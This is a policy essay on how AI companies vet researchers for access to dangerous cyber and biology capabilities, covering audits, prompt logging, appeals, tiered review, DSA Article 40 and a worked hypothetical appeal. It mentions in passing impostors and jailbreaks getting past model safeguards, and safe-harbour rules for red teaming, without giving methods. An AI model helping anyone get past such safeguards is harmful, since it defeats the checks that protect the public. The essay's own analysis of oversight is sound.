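### Who could audit AI access programs now

In December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, *Reuters* reported. The agreement carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the hiring deadline.

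Vetting users is arguably an internal control, so these auditors might examine it. Whether they look at refusals probably depends on the standards. An auditor hired to reassure the government about safety will ask whether the company gave access to anyone dangerous, but no one involved has an obvious reason to ask whether it wrongly refused a virologist. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, which makes the auditors less independent than the CDC and the USDA now are when they inspect each other's laboratories.

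Government testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, mainly test what models can do and how well their safeguards hold. They would be well placed to test vetting with fake applicants, because an impostor who gains Red Team Access has bypassed the safeguards, just as someone with a jailbreak has. Reviewing refused applications would be new work for them. A US institute would also have a conflict of interest in auditing Anthropic's Specialized Access tier, because US officials help review its applications.

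The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as *The Next Web* reported that month. These powers concern whether a model and its developer comply with the EU's AI Act. The act's code of practice mentions limiting access to vetted users as a possible safety measure, so the Commission could ask whether a company's vetting is strict enough. The act gives refused applicants no right to access.

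All three are therefore better suited to finding false approvals than false denials. The obvious way for companies to respond to such audits is to refuse more people. The easiest correction would be for the Accord's standards to require the decision log and a sample of refusals.

A stronger option is to keep auditors on the premises. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests this for checking whether companies obey limits on research, and notes that the US has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. A resident auditor would see an ordinary week, which Dugway's inspectors rarely did. But a resident auditor can come to share the staff's views, and few companies refuse enough researchers to keep one busy on refusals alone.

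### The price of logging prompts

Auditing approved users means reading their requests to the model, or at least storing them so that somebody can. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its cyber program, except that organisations already exempt from retention for its strongest models keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing a system that will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. An independent researcher on a personal plan will probably get neither the exemption nor control over storage.

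Prompts show more about a researcher's work than a freezer inventory does. A penetration tester's conversations can reveal a client's weak points, and anyone who stole them could use them to attack the client. The virologist's would contain her unpublished ideas, and the company that stores them sells tools to her competitors. Federal inspectors can also read her laboratory notebooks, but they have to ask for them and don't keep a copy of every page.

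A company can better protect the confidentiality of researchers' work while still monitoring their use. It can delete ordinary prompts quickly and keep only those its software flags, record which employees open a user's conversations and why, and promise not to use the conversations for training or product research. An auditor who checks refusals doesn't need the prompts, because the decision log covers the application, not the research. The log is also sensitive because it links names to passports and suspicions, so an auditor should normally see it with the names removed.

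Deleting records quickly also causes problems. A 30-day record captures only a fragment of a six-month project, whether it belongs to an attacker or an honest researcher. If the company suspends the virologist in month eight because one request looked alarming, the earlier conversations that would explain it may be gone. Laboratories keep select agent records for three years partly so that they can answer questions like this. A company that deletes after 30 days should let her download her own history as she goes, with a hash so that a reviewer can later confirm she hasn't altered it.

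## A fair vetting procedure for dangerous AI capabilities

Anthropic answers many applicants within days but has published no way to appeal. The DEA promises a full hearing and went months without a judge to hold one. An AI company could combine the parts of these systems that work:

1. The company publishes numbered versions of its criteria for each tier and lists what it accepts from people who lack the usual documents. Applicants can then judge their chances in advance, as they can with the restricted person list.
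2. It asks for more evidence in the more dangerous tiers, as the government does by requiring suitability assessments only for Tier 1 agents.
3. It sets itself a deadline and announces what happens if it misses it. Missing deadlines cost the DEA almost nothing, and Sue Sisley waited five years.
4. It gives a specific reason code with each refusal, because OpenAI's catch-all message left people unable to tell a bad photo from an ineligible account.
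5. It lets applicants use any lower tier they qualify for while they wait, as Anthropic already does.
6. A second reviewer, who had no part in the refusal, hears the appeal and looks for new evidence. Joseph Poett lost eight months while the FBI reviewed its own finding.
7. An outside panel can then check the facts and whether staff followed the criteria. The FBI dropped its suspicion of Poett within three months of a judge asking it a precise question.
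8. Staff can suspend a user at once, but the suspension ends after 14 days unless somebody who didn't order it renews it. The June order against Fable had no end date.
9. The company publishes yearly figures on refusals, as the Federal Select Agent Program does, and adds waiting times and appeals.
10. An outside auditor checks a random sample of refusals as well as approvals, and confirms the facts behind them. Dugway's inspectors read the procedures and missed the live anthrax.

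A company that can't afford all ten steps should begin with the criteria, the deadline and the reason code, which need no new institution. The later steps also depend on them. For example, a panel can't review a refusal that has no stated reason.

### Matching the effort to the danger

A bug hunter who wants help reading malware shouldn't go through the same process as a team that wants to make a virus spread more easily. The company could set three levels:

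| | Common security work | Sensitive work | Highest-risk projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Analysing malware | Writing exploits | Attack tests on a power grid |
| Evidence | Photo ID and a short description | Credentials, or a supervisor who answers for the work | A specific project, with consent from the owner or a biosafety committee |
| First decision | Software, with a person reading each refusal | One reviewer | Two reviewers who must agree |
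| Deadline | 2 days | 14 days | 45 days |
| If the company misses it | Access opens, with monitoring | A senior reviewer decides within 3 days | A senior reviewer decides, and access stays closed |
| Appeal | Second reviewer | Second reviewer, then the panel | Second reviewer, then panel members cleared to see secret evidence |
| Suspension with no review after 14 days | Access returns | Access returns | Access stays closed and a senior reviewer must decide within 2 days |

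The first two deadlines are Anthropic's own targets for its lower cyber tiers. Access opens after a missed deadline only at the first level, where an attacker can do the least harm.

Suppose 100,000 people apply in a year, 90,000 for common work, 9,800 for sensitive work and 200 for the highest-risk projects. If the reviews take five minutes, three hours and 40 hours each, the total is

7,500 + 29,400 + 8,000 = 44,900 hours

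or about 25 full-time jobs. Giving everyone the 40-hour review would take 4 million hours, or more than 2,200 jobs.

### An independent researcher's appeal

Joan Tillery, a hypothetical security researcher, works alone. She has bought a second-hand infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient's vein, and suspects that an attacker could change the dose. The manufacturer has ignored her emails, so she wants a model to help her write an exploit. Under the rules in force in December 2026, Anthropic wouldn't let her apply for access to exploit development, and OpenAI would probably limit her to Blue.

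On 1 March 2027 she applies to a company that uses the ten-step procedure. She sends her passport and three CVE credits. On 3 March the company gives her access to the lowest tier, so she can start checking whether the flaw is real. On 12 March it refuses her the middle tier with the code "no accountable organisation". It explains in a short note that her passport and credits were fine, and that a university or a registered company could vouch for her.

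She has neither. But a local hospital owns six of the same pumps, and its device security engineer agrees to take them out of use and supervise her. On 17 March she appeals. The second reviewer rings the hospital on the number from its website and confirms the arrangement, but upholds the refusal on 24 March because hospitals aren't on the published list. Both reviewers have followed the rules.

Tillery goes to the outside panel on 26 March. On 14 April it finds that the company requires an organisation so that somebody besides the researcher answers for the work, and that the hospital would do this as well as a university. It recommends approving the project and leaves the judgement about danger to the company. The company agrees on 19 April, on three conditions:

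- Tillery may write exploits only for the six pumps, on a network with no outside connection.
- The engineer can read her requests and stop the work.
- The permission ends on 18 July.

On 12 May the monitoring software flags a request about a different pump, and staff suspend Tillery's exploit access. A reviewer who didn't order the suspension calls her, and she explains that the hospital has lent her a newer model. On 14 May the company restores her access and adds the seventh pump to her permission. In June it adds hospitals to its list, so the next applicant won't need to appeal.

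The researcher waited 49 days for permission, but she could use the lowest tier for most of that time. She should have been refused if she had wanted to attack pumps connected to patients. An impostor would probably have been caught when the reviewer phoned the hospital. The choice of supervisor also matters, because the manufacturer could have stopped the work as soon as it became embarrassing if it had been in that role.

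### What earlier proposals do about refusals

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) set out the idea behind today's access programs. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and controls who uses it and for what. If it doesn't want people to use a model for medical diagnosis, it can turn those users away instead of stripping medicine out of the training data, and so keep the model useful for others.

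Shevlane acknowledged that this could concentrate power in the developers, and suggested that governments or independent bodies set the standards for access. Another suggestion was a central service that hosts many developers' models and employs experts to decide who may use them. These changes would give outsiders a say in the rules, but a refused researcher would still need a way to show that someone had misapplied them.

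*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is about people who test AI models for flaws, which often means breaking the terms of service. It reported that access programs often didn't notify people they had rejected, and it found evidence of an appeals process for enforcement decisions at only three of seven developers. It asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly, and to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts. It also asked companies to answer applications within a set time, give reasons, restore wrongly suspended accounts, and not be the only judge of good faith.

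Protection that depends on what researchers do doesn't exclude people without an employer. It works well for someone who tricks a model into writing racist jokes, but badly for someone who asks for a more transmissible virus, because the model has already answered by the time anyone judges the researcher's conduct.

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, according to the Federation of American Scientists. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the security company HackerOne published a standard authorisation that companies can offer to people who test their AI systems.

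Biosecurity researchers have proposed controlling the data that teaches AI models about dangerous viruses. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) sets out the plan, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, gives more detail. The plan sorts new data into five biosecurity data levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 4 covers data on changes that make a potential pandemic virus spread faster, cause worse disease or evade immunity better, and users would need screening before they saw it.

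Of these three proposals, theirs covers refusals in the most detail. Researchers would get an answer within a guaranteed time and could appeal to a neutral body. The team points to the National Institutes of Health, whose committees decide who may see individual people's genetic data. Scientists have waited months for decisions and complained that they are arbitrary and difficult or impossible to appeal. The team wants Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear rules. These would also apply to privately funded scientists, whereas the current rules on dual-use research mostly apply to institutions that take government money.

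### The first applicants under Article 40

The EU already has a vetting procedure in law, with deadlines and a right of review. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request non-public data from the largest online platforms to study risks to society, such as election interference. A national regulator decides who qualifies, so the platform can't choose which critics get access. The article covers access to data rather than to dangerous capabilities, but it could soon matter to an AI company because the EU has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine.

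Catalina Goanta, a legal scholar, and Anda Iamnitchi, a computer scientist, applied with a colleague for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator refused them on 19 February 2026, within its limit of 80 working days. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) explain in *If at first you don’t succeed* that they failed five of seven conditions. They worked full time at Dutch universities but hadn't proved that they were eligible researchers, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority.

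The researchers had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to govern the case, but they learned that the Dutch assessment was only advisory and that Irish law applied. They had also applied before much of the guidance existed. The Irish regulator published guidance in February 2026, the month it refused them, according to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

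*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications for data access from researchers by 19 May. A Commission official said that the process was improving, though nobody had yet obtained data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In September, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarised a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, who reported that regulators had still approved no application for non-public data more than ten months after the portal opened. Regulators were first going through several rounds of questions with applicants, which may explain how months can pass without anyone missing the 80-day limit.

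Refused applicants have good remedies on paper, but these won't help much until the regulator approves somebody. Under the Irish statute, in the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), an applicant has 14 days to ask for a review by an independent person, who gives the applicant reasons but can only recommend that the regulator reconsider. A researcher whose access the regulator proposes to end can ask for the same review.

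Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame their own preparation and think strict conditions suit such sensitive data. The refusal they received was more useful than most refusals from AI companies, because they learned from it which conditions they had failed to meet. But the regulator could have dealt with the language problem by email in the first week.

### Who should run the vetting

| | Each company | Shared industry body | Government licence | Independent institution |
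|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days | Days or weeks | Months, sometimes years | Weeks |
| Expertise | Its own models and users | Several companies' experience | Secret intelligence | The applicant's field |
| Liability for a bad approval | The company | Depends on the members' agreement | Courts rarely hold agencies liable | Depends on its contract with the company |
| Main source of capture | Sales targets and fear of scandal | The largest members | Politics | Funders and the companies that supply the models |
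| Appeal | Whatever the company offers | Whatever the members agree | Agency review, then a court | Its own rules, if the company accepts the result |

A company knows what its model can do and can watch how people use it, but two companies can judge the same danger very differently. In April 2026 OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to its cyber program, while Anthropic had opened Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. These differences let researchers refused by one company try another, but they also let attackers do so.

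A shared industry body would let researchers prove their identity once, and could spot a forged passport that one company had already rejected. Small developers that can't afford reviewers could use it too. But its mistakes would apply at every participating company, and competitors who decide together which customers to refuse may break competition law.

A government licence would give a refused applicant the strongest rights, because she could go to court. An agency can also check intelligence files and bind every company at once. But governments can take a long time, as the DEA and Article 40 show, or act suddenly, as Lutnick did with his order. Some scientists may also distrust the government. Some experts interviewed by Carter and Butchello warned that foreign scientists might find it hard to join a platform run by the US government. One said that scientists might not want to identify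 themselves in case their research interests made them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

An independent institution with no product to sell, such as a university consortium, could judge research. Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies let universities and nonprofits authorise researchers, starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing power with academics. The University of Michigan had played a similar role in research on Meta's user data. Each institution would answer for misuse by the people it approved, which would give it a reason to be careful, perhaps too careful. Longpre and colleagues also warned that companies might pick only a few partners and leave out their critics.

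An institution that doesn't control the model also has limited power. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African projects that evaluated AI. African researchers often supplied languages, data and test questions while others controlled the computers and access to the models. Those who designed an evaluation without controlling such resources had at most partial independence. Similarly, a vetting institution could approve Tillery, but the company could still withdraw the model unless a contract prevented it.

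The best arrangement probably divides the work. The company makes the first decision, because most applications are routine and speed matters. An independent institution runs the outside panel and finds supervisors for people without employers. The government licenses only the highest-risk projects, where its intelligence is most useful and applicants most need to be able to go to court. The company should remain responsible for telling applicants who has their files, to avoid the kind of stalemate that held up the marijuana growers.

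### If one wrong approval is a catastrophe

Critics could say that a fair process is a luxury when one mistake might start a pandemic. Suppose that a highest-risk project is worth $2 million and that misuse would do $100 billion of harm. Approval is then worthwhile only if the chance of misuse is below

$2 million ÷ $100 billion = 1 in 50,000

A company that approved 200 projects a year, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a disaster, would expect one disaster every 250 years. If its reviewers had underestimated the risk by a factor of ten, it would expect one every 25 years, and no audit could reveal the error in time.

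This is a strong argument against approving many such projects, but a weaker one against explaining refusals or correcting mistakes, which can be done without granting anyone access. It is also a reason to make the outside panel's findings binding only on questions of fact, because a panel that could overrule the reviewers' assessment of the danger might push them to approve doubtful projects.

The company can also change what access an approved researcher gets. For the most dangerous data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments, where researchers send their code to a secured computer and staff check the results before releasing them. If such checks stopped nine in ten attempts at misuse, the company could accept an applicant with a 1 in 5,000 chance of attempting it. No reviewer is that certain about a stranger, so there may be capabilities that a company should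 offer to nobody. It should publish that rule so that researchers don't waste time applying.

### If anyone can download a similar model

Vetting the users of one model does little if attackers can download another that is nearly as good, because vetting prevents only the extra harm that the restricted model makes possible. Honest researchers can download the other model too, as Hugging Face did during its break-in, so a refusal also harms them less. As the difference between the models narrows, both the benefit of vetting and the harm of refusals shrink, but the paperwork stays the same.

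A company should give each tier an expiry date. Every six months it could test the best downloadable models on the tasks that the tier restricts, much as Anthropic tested weaker models on Amazon's jailbreak. If they do about as well as the restricted model, the company should open the tier to everyone. The company would profit from finding that its restrictions were obsolete, so the auditor should repeat the tests.

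Restricting access may protect more in biology, because a model's abilities there depend heavily on its training data. Evo 2's developers trained it on genomes but left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and it did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Some members of the biosecurity data team then trained it further on human viruses, and it became better at predicting which mutations help the virus that causes COVID-19 evade immunity. So even if a developer publishes a model without the dangerous knowledge, anyone with the right data can restore some of it through further training.

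That supports vetting people who want the data, even when the model is openly available. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that such controls could make it safer to release models openly. But their rules would cover only new data, and they concede that the levels would need revision if models could learn the dangerous properties from ordinary genetic sequences. They would also lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak, when vaccine developers need data fastest.

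### If only large institutions can manage the process

Formal procedures tend to favour people with lawyers and administrators. Goanta and Iamnitchi worked at established universities, and two members of their team had taken part in a pilot of the Article 40 process, yet they still failed. They now advise applicants to involve data protection, security and legal staff from the start, and describe the process as "an institutional application with a researcher's face". Tillery has no such staff, and many programs would turn her away even earlier, since five of the ten that Lavinda examined accept only certain types of institution.

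The company does most of the work in the ten steps. Tillery writes a description, an appeal and a letter to the panel, and the reviewers make the phone calls. The panel should investigate for itself, as a good ombuds does, so that applicants don't need a lawyer to present their case. Publishing separate figures for individuals and organisations would show whether this is enough.

Supervision also makes researchers dependent on their supervisors. The hospital can end Tillery's project by withdrawing its engineer, whether for good reasons or because it dislikes her findings, and it could charge her for supervision. If a supervisor withdraws without reporting misuse, the company should pause the dangerous work, keep the lower tier open and give the researcher 30 days to find another supervisor before it cancels the permission.
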